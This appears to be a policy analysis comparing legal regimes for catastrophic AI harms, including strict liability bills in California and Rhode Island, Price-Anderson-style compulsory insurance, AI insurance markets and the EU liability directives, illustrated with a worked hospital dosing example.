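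Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, called the rules in an earlier draft of SB-1047 reasonable but thought the draft should have gone further. It required a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harms. Weil noted that the state could hardly prove a plan inadequate if nobody had thought of a better one at the time. He wanted labs to ask what would make their systems safe rather than what would stop the attorney general from proving a violation. He also thought it was a mistake to link penalties to training costs, which may have little to do with how dangerous a model is. The final version replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which addressed neither criticism.

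The bill passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that it applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions and ignored smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He did not criticize the duty of reasonable care or the lawsuits in his veto message, and he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The veto is therefore weak evidence of how a governor would treat a liability bill. The ARCH Act would avoid his complaint about basic functions because it imposes no standards on them, but a dangerous model from a small company would still not be covered.

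California's next frontier AI bill, SB 53 of 2025, was mostly about disclosure. Amendments cut its maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee.

### Rhode Island's test, which treats the model like a person

Under the Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, a court would judge the model's conduct as if a person had done it, and the developer would not be liable if the user or a firm that modified the model could have anticipated that conduct. The House version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), used the same size threshold as SB 1047. It covered only people who were not using the model and excluded defamation.

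The bill also gave developers two defenses. One was that the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. The other was that the model merely performed worse than its user expected, in a way that would not be negligent in a person. The word "strict" is therefore a little misleading, because liability can still depend on how the model's conduct compares with a careful person's, though not on how careful the developer was.

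In the hospital case, a pharmacist who confused micrograms with milligrams would usually be negligent, so the lab would probably be liable for all the deaths, whether there were 98 or 102. The lab could escape liability if the small firm's tests had shown the error before the hospitals used the software, because the firm could then have anticipated it. The families could then recover only from the firm, which has $20 million.

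| | ARCH Act | SB 1047 | Rhode Island, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue the developer | Victims and the attorney general | The attorney general | Victims who were not using the model |
| 102 deaths | Lab pays, however careful it was | Lab pays only if it broke one of the bill's duties | Lab pays unless the model was as careful as a competent pharmacist |
| 98 deaths | Act does not apply | Same as above | Same as above |
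| A criminal misuses the model | Unclear | Covered if the lab was careless | Not covered |
| Before any harm | Probably nothing | Penalties and court orders | Nothing |

The bill stalled in committee. On February 11, 2025, a House committee recommended holding it for further study (FastDemocracy, *HB 5224*, 2025), and a Senate committee did the same five weeks later (FastDemocracy, *SB 358*, 2025). The sponsors had presented it as a narrow bill about accidents, and Weil called it "innovation-friendly" (Rhode Island General Assembly, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI*, 2025).

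A much broader version followed in February 2026. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) dropped the size threshold, so it would have applied to a start-up that fine-tuned a small model. It also covered injuries to users. But the two defenses became absolute and would have blocked claims under existing law too. If a lab carelessly skipped a test and its model then made an error that a competent pharmacist might also have made, a family that can now sue the lab for negligence would have lost that claim. BillTrack50 lists the bill's last action as another recommendation for further study, on March 26.

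Local businesses opposed both versions. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) cited Newsom's veto and gave the example of a medical billing start-up founded by two Brown University students, though it conceded that the start-up was too small for the bill to cover. The later version had no size threshold, so the Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) could fairly use the same example without that concession. It mainly argued that whoever controls a step in building or using an AI system should be responsible for that step, and that the original developer can see little of what its customers do.

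Arnold argues the opposite in the Senate statement, that the firms closest to an accident are often the first to be sued but the least able to prevent it or pay for it. Both points hold in the hospital example, where the lab caused the error but the firm could have added a simple limit on doses. The ARCH Act gives the firm little reason to do so beyond its ordinary exposure to negligence suits, and it bars the lab from making the firm share the cost by contract. A lab in that position can charge more, insist on safeguards or stop serving hospitals, as DuPont stopped supplying the makers of medical implants.

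### Should a careful company pay?

Some critics who share the institute's worries about AI think strict liability is unfair to a developer that did everything it could, since nobody can yet guarantee how a model will behave. They point out that laws against indirect discrimination usually let defendants justify what they did. One reply is that somebody has to bear the loss, and the company that profits from the model has more reason to bear it than a patient who never chose the model.

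Strict liability treats careful and careless companies differently only on average. Suppose a careless lab has a 4% chance each year of an accident that does $1 billion of harm. A careful rival spends $10 million a year on extra tests and cuts the chance to 1%. The careless lab can expect to pay an average of $40 million a year, and the careful one $20 million, including the tests. Over ten years, however, the careless lab has about a 66% chance of paying nothing, and the careful lab has about a 10% chance of paying at least $1 billion. The rule therefore rewards care only if managers, investors or insurers judge a lab by its risk of accidents and not by whether it has had one.

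Under a negligence rule, a careful lab would not be liable for the harm it caused, and its victims would get no compensation. The critics suggest a compromise in which the developer has to prove that it was careful, as airlines must after some accidents. This would solve the problem the institute stresses most, that the evidence is inside the labs. It would not solve Weil's problem, because a lab that took every known precaution would still avoid liability. Reversing the burden of proof would achieve nearly everything strict liability would if harm mostly comes from labs skipping known precautions, but much less if it mostly comes from failures that nobody knows how to prevent.

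The experts needed to prove that a lab was careless would cost more than a $50,000 claim is worth, so a fault rule often leaves labs immune from such claims. Families with a claim of $408 million can afford experts. The ARCH Act therefore removes the need to prove fault only for the victims who could best afford to prove it. Its supporters could answer that undiscovered precautions matter most for disasters, and that a narrow bill is easier to pass.

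The ARCH Act's narrowness also makes it easier for skeptical legislators to support, because they would not have to accept insurance minimums or near-miss awards based on someone else's forecast. In this respect the Act fits Weil's argument about disagreement better than his own proposal does, but it does so by leaving out measures he thinks the largest risks require. The Act also weakens the critics' objection that AI is unlike blasting, which everyone agrees is dangerous, because a developer pays only after its model has caused a disaster.

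### A rule without instructions

The same critics object that strict liability gives developers no guidance on good practice. They would rather turn the best ideas about AI safety into specific legal duties, and they reject the claim that judges can't do this. American courts, for example, have decided cases that depended on the engineering of a chainsaw, with help from experts.

Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, thinks that instructions are part of the problem. Doctors order unnecessary tests to protect themselves from malpractice suits, yet hospital staff don't reliably wash their hands, which protects patients. He concludes that hospitals should pay for any harm that occurs under their care, so that they can avoid paying only by preventing harm. His model is workers' compensation. Once American employers had to pay for every injury at work,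 they began to install safety devices and enforce safety rules.

That example is encouraging, but factory injuries were common, so employers soon learned which machines were dangerous. Catastrophes are too rare for a lab to learn much from them. Detailed duties are more useful for preventing catastrophes, because a company can follow the duties without having had an accident.

The companion bill supplies some of the missing guidance. A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether someone could have stopped it in time, whether its safeguards resisted foreseeable attempts to get around them, and whether independent testers had enough time and access. But the list relies on words like "reasonable" and "appropriate", and a developer that follows it could still lose. SB 1047 was more specific about shutdowns, audits and reports, but it also left courts to decide what counted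 as reasonable care, so neither bill specifies exactly what would protect a developer from a suit.

The critics also doubt that strict liability can pass. Rhode Island's committees have shelved it two years in a row, while SB 1047, a fault-based bill, reached the governor's desk. This slightly supports their doubt, although SB 1047 did not become law either.

### Small developers and open weights

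The 10^26 threshold exempts small companies for now. Weil wrote in May 2024 that nobody had yet trained a model with that much computing, and the institute's summary now names OpenAI and Meta as examples of companies above the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will exceed it too. SB 1047 would have required an agency to update its threshold every year. The ARCH Act has no such mechanism, so each state would have to amend its law to change the threshold.

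Open-weight release is harder to accommodate. Under the bill, a developer that publishes its weights is strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that a copy or a modified version causes within five years. Wentworth argues that liability isn't a ban, because a railroad whose sparks burn crops can pay the farmers, raise its fares and keep running if its trains are worth more than the damage. But a developer that gives its weights away has no prices to raise and cannot see who uses the copies.

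One of Wentworth's readers objected that misuse differs from carelessness because criminals adapt to whatever safeguards the maker adds. The reader added that one attack could bankrupt a company whose product does more good than harm. Another asked whether the September 11 attacks should have bankrupted Boeing. A reply put Boeing's net worth at about $150 billion, so the company would have survived even paying $10 million for each of the roughly 3,000 deaths, but a nonprofit or start-up that published a model would not survive similar damages.

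Weil accepted in 2024 that SB 1047 might discourage open release, but thought the risk justified this. He argued that a developer should restrict access to its model if it cannot be confident that the model is harmless in the wrong hands. The ARCH Act may instead encourage open release. Its general rule has no five-year limit and does not require the harm to be foreseeable. If courts read the open-weight clause as replacing that rule, a lab that published its weights would stop being liable after five years, while a lab whose weights were stolen would remain liable for as long as the thieves could use them. Arnold warned the Senate about this incentive in 2023, noting that a company can avoid liability for theft by publishing what might be stolen. The open-weight clause applies only to "high-capability" models, a term the bill never defines.

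Arnold suggested letting developers apply for a safe harbor, or limiting strict liability to the largest companies, which can afford to secure their models. The ARCH Act takes the second approach. It would still place the greatest burden on American companies that publish model weights, because their foreign rivals are largely beyond the reach of American courts.

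## Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent: the Price-Anderson Act

The ARCH Act would make a lab liable for a disaster without ensuring that it could pay. American law has tried to do both for the nuclear industry since 1957, when companies were reluctant to build power plants because a single accident could cost more than any of them owned. The Price-Anderson Act limited what they could owe and required them to keep money available up to that limit. Trout wants to adapt this arrangement to AI, and Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that experts discussed a similar idea at a Washington event on rogue AI agents in October 2026.

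### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Every large nuclear plant must carry as much private liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million per site. One pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, sells all of it. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors.

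If the damage exceeds $500 million, the operators of all large reactors in the country pay the rest, with an equal share for each reactor. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* (2026) limits the share for each reactor to $158,026,000 per accident and $24,714,000 in any one year. With 95 reactors, the pool can raise about $15 billion. A 5% surcharge and the site's own policy bring the total to about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that.

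The Act also directs all claims to the operator, which lawyers call channeling. The operator's insurance covers anyone a court holds responsible, so the maker of a faulty valve that caused an accident would not have to pay the victims. Under a rule like this, DuPont would have had much less reason to stop supplying implant makers. Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so claims don't spread across thousands of insurers. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must waive most of its legal defenses, which the Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), an industry body, calls a type of "no-fault" coverage. The insurance also covers accidents caused by theft or sabotage. The ARCH Act, by contrast, leaves it unclear whether a criminal's act would release the developer from liability.

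Three losses of different sizes show how the layers work.

| Damage to the public | Site's own policy pays | Each of the 95 reactors pays | Left for Congress to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $47 million, over two years | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $166 million, over about seven years | $83.7 billion |

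In the last row, victims can be sure of about 16 cents for each dollar they lost. Congress has promised to consider further relief, but the Act does not specify where the money would come from (Congressional Research Service, *Price-Anderson Act*, 2025).

The pool largely solves the judgment-proof problem up to the cap. Operators must show every year that they could pay their share, for example with a letter of credit. If an operator does not pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf, take a lien on its property and suspend its license. But the owner of the failed reactor pays the same $166 million as everyone else, which is less than 0.2% of a $100 billion loss. It would also lose a very expensive plant, but the damages themselves give it little reason to be careful.

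The site policies worked well in the one serious American accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not spend, and families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers paid about $71 million in total, of which $29 million went on expenses rather than to victims, according to Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the NRC. Delivering each dollar to victims therefore cost about 70 cents, somewhat less than in ordinary lawsuits. Even so, the last case did not end until 2003.

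No accident has yet been large enough to require payments from the other reactors. Arceneaux and colleagues put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan at more than $200 billion, over twelve times the American cap. The most extreme accidents that American plants have projected would cost between $6.05 billion and $56.8 billion, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). The upper end of that range also exceeds the cap.

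The government's part is smaller than AI proposals sometimes suggest. In 1957 it promised up to $500 million on top of $60 million of private insurance. As more reactors joined the pool, their payments replaced that promise, and it effectively ended for large reactors in 1982. It survives for reactors below 100 megawatts, which do not join the pool. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors could therefore produce 462 megawatts with one policy of at most $74 million, and the government would pay for further damage up to a total of $560 million. An AI law that covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing could similarly miss small but dangerous models.

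### Trout's version for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would apply a similar regime to "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the way the system failed, or the type of threat, such as a biological weapon. Developers of frontier models would face liability of three kinds at once:

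- It would be strict, so a developer could not escape by showing that it had been careful. It could still argue that the victim wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it.
- It would be exclusive, so victims could not sue the firms that built products on the model.
- It would be limited, so the developer would owe nothing above a cap.

Exclusivity is the largest departure from the ARCH Act. In the hospital example, if the deaths counted as a Critical AI Occurrence, the small firm that set the doses would no longer face negligence suits and would have less reason to add a simple dose limit. Trout accepts that a model's users can sometimes prevent harm, but thinks they can do less as models become more autonomous and developers know more than users do. He also expects that having a single liable party would reduce lawsuits and premiums, because an insurer would not face claims against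 many of its customers for the same accident.

The developer would have to carry insurance. This would turn an uncertain future cost into a premium it pays now, and would help with the winner's curse because insurers usually charge more when they are unsure of a risk.

Covered events would be harder to define for AI than for nuclear power. A release of radiation from a licensed site is fairly easy to identify, whereas *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each kind should have. Events that "easily could have" caused a catastrophe are even harder to define, because a court would have to decide how close a small accident came to being a large one. This is part of why near-miss damages are difficult.

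If five labs copied the pool and had to raise $200 billion between them, each would owe up to $40 billion, about 240 times what one reactor owes. Spread over seven years, that is $5.7 billion a year. The largest labs might manage it, but an accident that reduced confidence in all AI companies would hurt them just when they had to pay.

### The subsidy in the cap

Critics of Price-Anderson call the cap an unjustified subsidy, since the industry does not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The subsidy equals the expected damage above the cap. Arceneaux and colleagues report a 5% chance of core damage over ten years, apparently for all US reactors together, or about 0.5% a year. Suppose one such accident in ten did $56.8 billion of damage and the rest stayed below the cap. The excess would be $40.5 billion, making the subsidy about $20 million a year, or a little over $200,000 per reactor.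 If the bad accident cost $200 billion, as Fukushima did, the subsidy would be just under $1 million per reactor each year.

That subsidy is modest for a plant, but its size depends on the estimated risk. If severe accidents are ten times as likely, the subsidy is ten times as large. Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk from decades of operating experience and detailed models of how reactors fail. Nobody has a comparable estimate for a frontier AI model, so a legislature that capped AI liability would grant a subsidy of unknown size.

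Trout answers that a cap already exists in practice, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. He argues that it would therefore be an improvement to set the legal cap well above that amount and require insurance. He suggests that a cap much greater than about $200 billion would probably reduce AI development without making developers more careful.

The argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. A company worth $2 trillion, as Anthropic reportedly is, could in principle pay for $1 trillion of damage, and a $200 billion cap would relieve it of 80% of that liability. Trout's rule would now require a cap above $2 trillion, far more than insurers could cover. A legislature could still require $200 billion of insurance without capping the company's liability.

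### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout proposes that the government insure developers directly against risks that no insurer will cover. He argues that governments already bear much of this risk, because they cannot credibly promise to refuse help to disaster victims or to let an important industry collapse, so they might as well charge for it in advance.

The fee for insuring nuclear reactor operators is a poor model for AI. The government multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so an operator could lower its fee only by building a smaller reactor, however safely it ran the plant. Trout would instead charge for each large training run according to its estimated risk. If experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000, for example, the fee would be $100 million.

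The estimates would come from his expert survey. Respondents have to be paid for honest answers before anyone knows whether they were right. Trout uses a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an estimate and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns a higher score if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

score = log (share who gave the answer / share that people predicted)

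If 30% of experts choose "1 in 1,000" when the group expected only 15% to do so, each of them scores log 2, a positive number. If only 10% choose it, their score is negative. The method works because people tend to think their own view is more common than others expect it to be, so an honest answer has the best chance of being surprisingly common.

Developers would take part too, since they often know most about their models, but they would have a reason to understate the risk. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, so that its answers affect only its rivals' fees, which it would rather see rise. He would fine developers that colluded to keep the estimates low.

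But the scoring rule measures agreement and surprise, not whether the estimates turn out to be accurate. If all the experts overlook the same risk, they can answer honestly and still set the fee far too low. The method also guarantees honest answers only if each respondent expects most of the others to be honest.

The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula called quadratic financing. A project would receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If one lab gave $4 million, the project would get only that $4 million. If four labs gave $1 million each, it would get $16 million, with the government paying the other $12 million. The formula favors research that several labs want but none would pay for alone, which addresses Weil's worry that liability handles safety research badly. Trout would also let the program expire unless lawmakers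 renewed it, so that it would not continue after it stopped being useful.

### When insurers make a company safer

A fully insured company no longer pays for its accidents, so it may take less care, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also by Trout, asks when an insurer does enough to overcome it. Insurers can inspect their customers, charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them, and pay for safety research.

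Suppose a lab has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident, and a $30 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $50 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking.

| Lab's assets | No insurance | Insurer can see the precaution | Insurer cannot see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | Saves $20 million, so the lab skips it | Saves $50 million, so the lab takes it | Saves nothing, so the lab skips it |
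| $50 billion | Saves $50 million, so the lab takes it | Saves $50 million, so the lab takes it | Saves nothing, so the lab skips it |

Compulsory insurance makes AI labs safer only if they would take too little care without it and the insurer can observe and reward greater care. Under those conditions, it can give a lab that could not have paid for an accident a reason to be more careful. If the insurer prices only the average risk, that lab's incentives don't improve, and a richer lab becomes more dangerous because the insurer would now pay for its accidents.

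Trout finds that both are most likely for rare catastrophes that harm outsiders. Customers already punish companies that sell dangerous products, so insurers have less to add there, but bystanders have no such influence. He cites evidence from environmental damage that companies with few assets take too little care and that compulsory insurance can help. In frontier AI he also sees a race for market share, too little spending on safety research that would help rivals, and overconfident founders.

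Trout wants a narrow insurance requirement that covers catastrophes above about $100 million, and he thinks a broad one would work badly. His version would encourage the labs to form a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. A lab could not meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, because a captive has no independent reason to be strict.

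The nuclear industry is his best example. Insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and a separate industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, also inspects them and shares good practices. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute raised them with the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the company's top executives lost their jobs. An accident at any plant would harm every operator and might cost them all money.

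But utilities mostly served separate regions, which made it easier to share what they learned. AI labs compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. The nuclear industry also had a government regulator that could shut down a plant. The nuclear case supports Trout's view that insurance cannot fully replace regulation, because it is evidence that insurers can help a strong regulator but much weaker evidence that they could succeed without one.

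### The lesson from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff, in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), think cyber insurance is the better comparison, and doubt that holding developers responsible for every harm is the best way to make AI safer. In earlier work with Daniel Woods, they described how insurers' response to a data breach can protect the customer in court at the expense of security. Lawyers direct the investigation to keep its findings confidential, so other companies never learn what went wrong. Schwarcz and another legal scholar, Kenneth Abraham, have also documented insurers that underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged those customers to complete checklists instead of improving safety.

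The design of Trout's proposal is part of his reply. A single insurer would have no rivals to undercut, and strict liability would leave less to litigate because nobody would need to prove that the lab had been careless. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, also suggest that insurers require a detailed technical report before settling a major claim.

Cyber insurance has also had some success. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, insurers in the 2010s worried that they could not assess the risk of attacks, and as a result safety measures such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, became standard. Multi-factor authentication was inexpensive and already existed, and insurers may be good at spreading precautions like this. To help develop new ones, they would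 have to fund research, as American car insurers did when they set up an institute that tests how well cars protect people in crashes.

### Insurers in 2026 are mostly backing away

No law requires AI developers to buy catastrophe insurance, and insurers have been seeking to cover less AI risk. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked state regulators to let them exclude AI claims from standard corporate policies, according to the newsletter AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Berkley's wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. State regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April 2026, according to reporting cited in the think tank CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

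Since January, insurers have also been able to use standard exclusions written by Verisk, which drafts much of the wording in American business policies. Form CG 40 47 removes generative AI from cover for both bodily injury and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation and some copyright claims. Form CG 40 48 removes it only from cover for advertising and personal injury. If the small firm in the hospital example had a policy with the first form, its general liability insurer would probably not pay for the patients' deaths. The families could then collect only from the firm's $20 million or from the lab.

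Insurers fear thousands of simultaneous claims from a failure in one widely used model more than a large loss at a single company. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. Trout and colleagues say that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers.

In a hypothetical example, an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year and will almost never pay more than $130 million. If all the firms use the same model, and claims arise only from a 1% annual chance that the model fails everywhere, the expected payout is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes $10 billion in a year when the model fails. The fair premium is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs about 77 times as much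 money in reserve in the second.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) starts from the classic tests of whether a risk is insurable, including whether losses happen at random, whether the largest possible loss is bounded, and whether customers can afford the premium. A shared model makes the bounded-loss test especially hard to meet.

Some insurers have begun to offer cover for AI risks. In March 2026 HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched an AI liability policy for small and medium businesses, which covers harms such as water damage caused by a chatbot's faulty installation guide. QBE added cover for fines under the EU AI Act, available only to companies that can show they comply with its governance rules. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout listed several start-ups competing to price AI risk, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which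 employs him.

Trout's employer would benefit from a larger market, and some of his co-authors on the 2026 report work for insurers, OpenAI or Anthropic, but their evidence is mostly discouraging. Much of the risk now falls under older policies that neither mention nor price AI. Almost half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Past claims are also a poor guide because the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. Trout and colleagues suggest basing premiums on tests of the AI system instead, and think cover in the billions of dollars is achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

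Even they advise insurers to exclude losses from the failure of an upstream model provider for now. For larger disasters, they suggest a mutual insurer for frontier developers, bonds that pay out after a catastrophe, and a government backstop. They warn that insurers might otherwise withdraw cover after a disaster, as they did with terrorism insurance after September 11, when construction projects stalled and aircraft stayed on the ground.

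Ordinary insurers exclude nuclear accidents completely, but victims do not suffer for it because Price-Anderson guarantees another source of money. Insurers now exclude AI risks without any such guarantee. Requiring developers to insure against their models' failures would cover losses at their source, but the insurer would then bear the whole correlated risk. Keith reports that the Washington experts noted that different companies' systems may also share the same weaknesses. Five labs in one pool could therefore have accidents together, which is much less likely for reactors in different states.

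### Could strict liability hurt the people it protects?

*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld 2026) argues that supporters of strict liability overlook the cost of insuring people twice. Geistfeld, a law professor, is leading a project on civil liability for AI at the American Law Institute, so his view may influence judges. Many scholars favor strict liability because victims will struggle to prove that an opaque system was defective. Geistfeld accepts that this problem may give companies too little reason to be careful. But many victims already have health insurance, and a company's liability insurance also covers the same injuries. Customers pay for both, through their health premiums and higher prices.

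Suppose an AI product causes $10 million of medical bills a year, all of which health insurance pays. Strict liability makes the company more careful, and the bills fall to $8 million. The company's liability insurer now pays $8 million in damages and spends another $8 million handling the claims, about the usual cost for lawsuits. If health insurers do not recover their money, customers pay $16 million more in prices to prevent $2 million of injuries. Half of that $16 million goes back to injured customers, but few people would choose to pay for a second reimbursement of a bill their health insurer had already covered.

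The argument depends on how much safer strict liability makes the product. If strict liability had prevented $9 million of injuries, the company's insurer would pay $1 million in damages and about $1 million in costs, and customers would be much better off. The argument also covers only insured losses. Health insurance does not pay for a lost life or for years of pain, and many people have no health insurance.

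Geistfeld's argument is weakest for the harms that Trout wants to cover. Someone injured by a stranger's AI agent did not buy the product, so she does not pay the higher price. In a catastrophe, health and property insurers might run out of money, and the developer's insurance would then pay for losses that no one else could. The argument is a good reason not to require insurance for everyday harm to customers, where Trout also expects insurers to achieve least.

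Weil and Arnold warn that even compulsory insurance does little without liability behind it. If gaps in the law, a safe harbor or federal preemption let companies escape responsibility, premiums no longer reflect the risk. A lab that would lose only one in ten of the lawsuits it should lose could pay premiums that reflect only about a tenth of the harm it causes, and those low premiums might be mistaken for proof that its models were safe. Price-Anderson largely avoids this problem after a severe accident by removing most of the operator's legal defenses.

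Weil's doubts about taxing AI are also a problem for his own side, because an insurer too has to measure the risk in advance to set a premium. The best answer is that an insurer has a better reason to investigate, since it loses its own money if it guesses too low and a tax authority does not. But for a disaster that may happen once in a century, an insurer could collect premiums for decades before learning that they were too low.

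## Disclosure duties that help victims prove their case: the European Union's two directives

Many victims of frontier AI would lose lawsuits they deserve to win, because the company that trained the model holds the records that show why it went wrong. The European Union proposed two directives to give victims access to those records and reduce what they must prove. It abandoned the AI Liability Directive but adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into their own law by December 9, 2026.

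### What a victim cannot see

Suppose the hospital accident happens in Germany and the lab that supplied the model is in California. After the update, the model misreads a unit, and the small firm's software gives one patient a thousand times the right dose. She survives with heart damage that costs her €400,000 in care and lost earnings.

To win a negligence claim against the lab, she has to show that it owed her a duty of care, which depends partly on whether it could have foreseen this kind of harm. The best evidence of that would be the lab's notes on how hospitals use its model. To show a breach, she needs to know which tests the lab ran on the update and what they found. To show causation, she has to prove that the model produced the wrong number, that a precaution the lab skipped would have prevented the error, and that the overdose damaged her heart. The lab and the small firm hold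 the logs, and the lab may replace the model before anyone tries to reproduce the error. Her loss is the only element she can easily prove from her own records, and she may never learn that an AI system set the dose.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that patients struggle to show whether the doctor or the software made the mistake, even when the doctor reviews each of the software's recommendations.

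A victim must prove both carelessness and causation, so her chances of proving each multiply. Suppose she has lost €10 million and, without the lab's records, has a 50% chance of proving carelessness and then a 40% chance of proving causation. Her overall chance is 20%, so she can expect to recover only €2 million from a suit that costs €3 million. She does not sue, and the lab pays nothing. If the records raise both chances to 80%, her overall chance is 64%. She sues, and the lab can expect to pay €6.4 million. Better access to evidence therefore gets more victims compensated and makes companies more careful.

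### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was a proposal to help victims with fault-based claims such as negligence. It would have kept each country's definition of fault and changed only how victims prove their case.

Under the proposal, a court could order a company to hand over evidence about a "high-risk" AI system, a category in the EU's AI Act that includes many medical devices and hiring tools. A victim could seek such an order before suing if she had already asked the company for the evidence and been refused, and if she had enough facts to make a claim plausible. If a company defied such an order during a lawsuit, the court would presume that it had breached the relevant duty of care.

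The proposal also included a presumption of causation, but only between the company's fault and the model's output. The victim still had to establish the fault, show that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and prove that the output injured her. The court would then presume that the fault caused the output unless the company rebutted this, for example by showing that its fault could not have done so. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

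The proposal did not cover harm caused when a person acted on an AI system's advice. The Commission reasoned that when a human makes the decision, causation is no harder to trace than in a case without AI. If an AI system had recommended the wrong dose and a nurse had set the drip herself, the directive would not have helped the patient. The same would be true of many injuries that follow a chatbot's bad advice.

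The Commission had considered combining these measures with strict liability for especially risky uses of AI, coupled with compulsory insurance. Consumer groups, academics and members of the public strongly supported this option, but most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate. The Commission chose to ease the burden of proof first and review the case for strict liability five years after the rules took effect. One reason it gave was that AI products that could endanger the public at large were not yet widely available.

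### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission announced on February 11, 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. Its only stated reason was "no foreseeable agreement", according to the IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, and it promised to consider another proposal or a different approach. It approved the withdrawal in July and published it in October (Council of the European Union, *Withdrawal of Commission proposals*, 2025).

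The lack of agreement does not explain the timing of the withdrawal. Poland, then chairing the Council of member states, had expressed interest in continuing the work, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Business opposition may have mattered. Mondaq's *Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* reports that the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU had called for withdrawal in January because it thought the rules added unnecessary complexity. US Vice President JD Vance had also just criticized European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that American pressure may have influenced the decision, but adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

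There was also reasonable doubt about whether Europe needed both directives. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, Axel Voss, a center-right German member of the European Parliament, worried in 2024 that the AI liability directive might overlap with the new product liability rules, but concluded that those rules left enough loopholes to justify going ahead with it.

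In 2022 the Commission warned that without common rules, member states would write their own, and it listed Italy among the countries considering this. Italy has since done so with a decree, in force since September 30, 2026, that gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence, a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut, and the right to claim directly from the defendant's liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament are now divided over whether to bring back European rules.

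### The Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The new directive treats software as a product, which settles a question that American courts have left open. Under the explanatory paragraphs in the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), software includes AI systems that customers use over the internet, and the developers of those systems count as manufacturers. The paragraphs exclude "information", such as the content of an e-book, so a court will have to decide whether a chatbot's harmful answer is information or the behavior of defective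 software.

The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but she gets help with each of the two difficult parts. Once she has sued and shown that her claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. This can include documents that the defendant has to create by compiling what it has. The court must then presume a defect in any of three situations:

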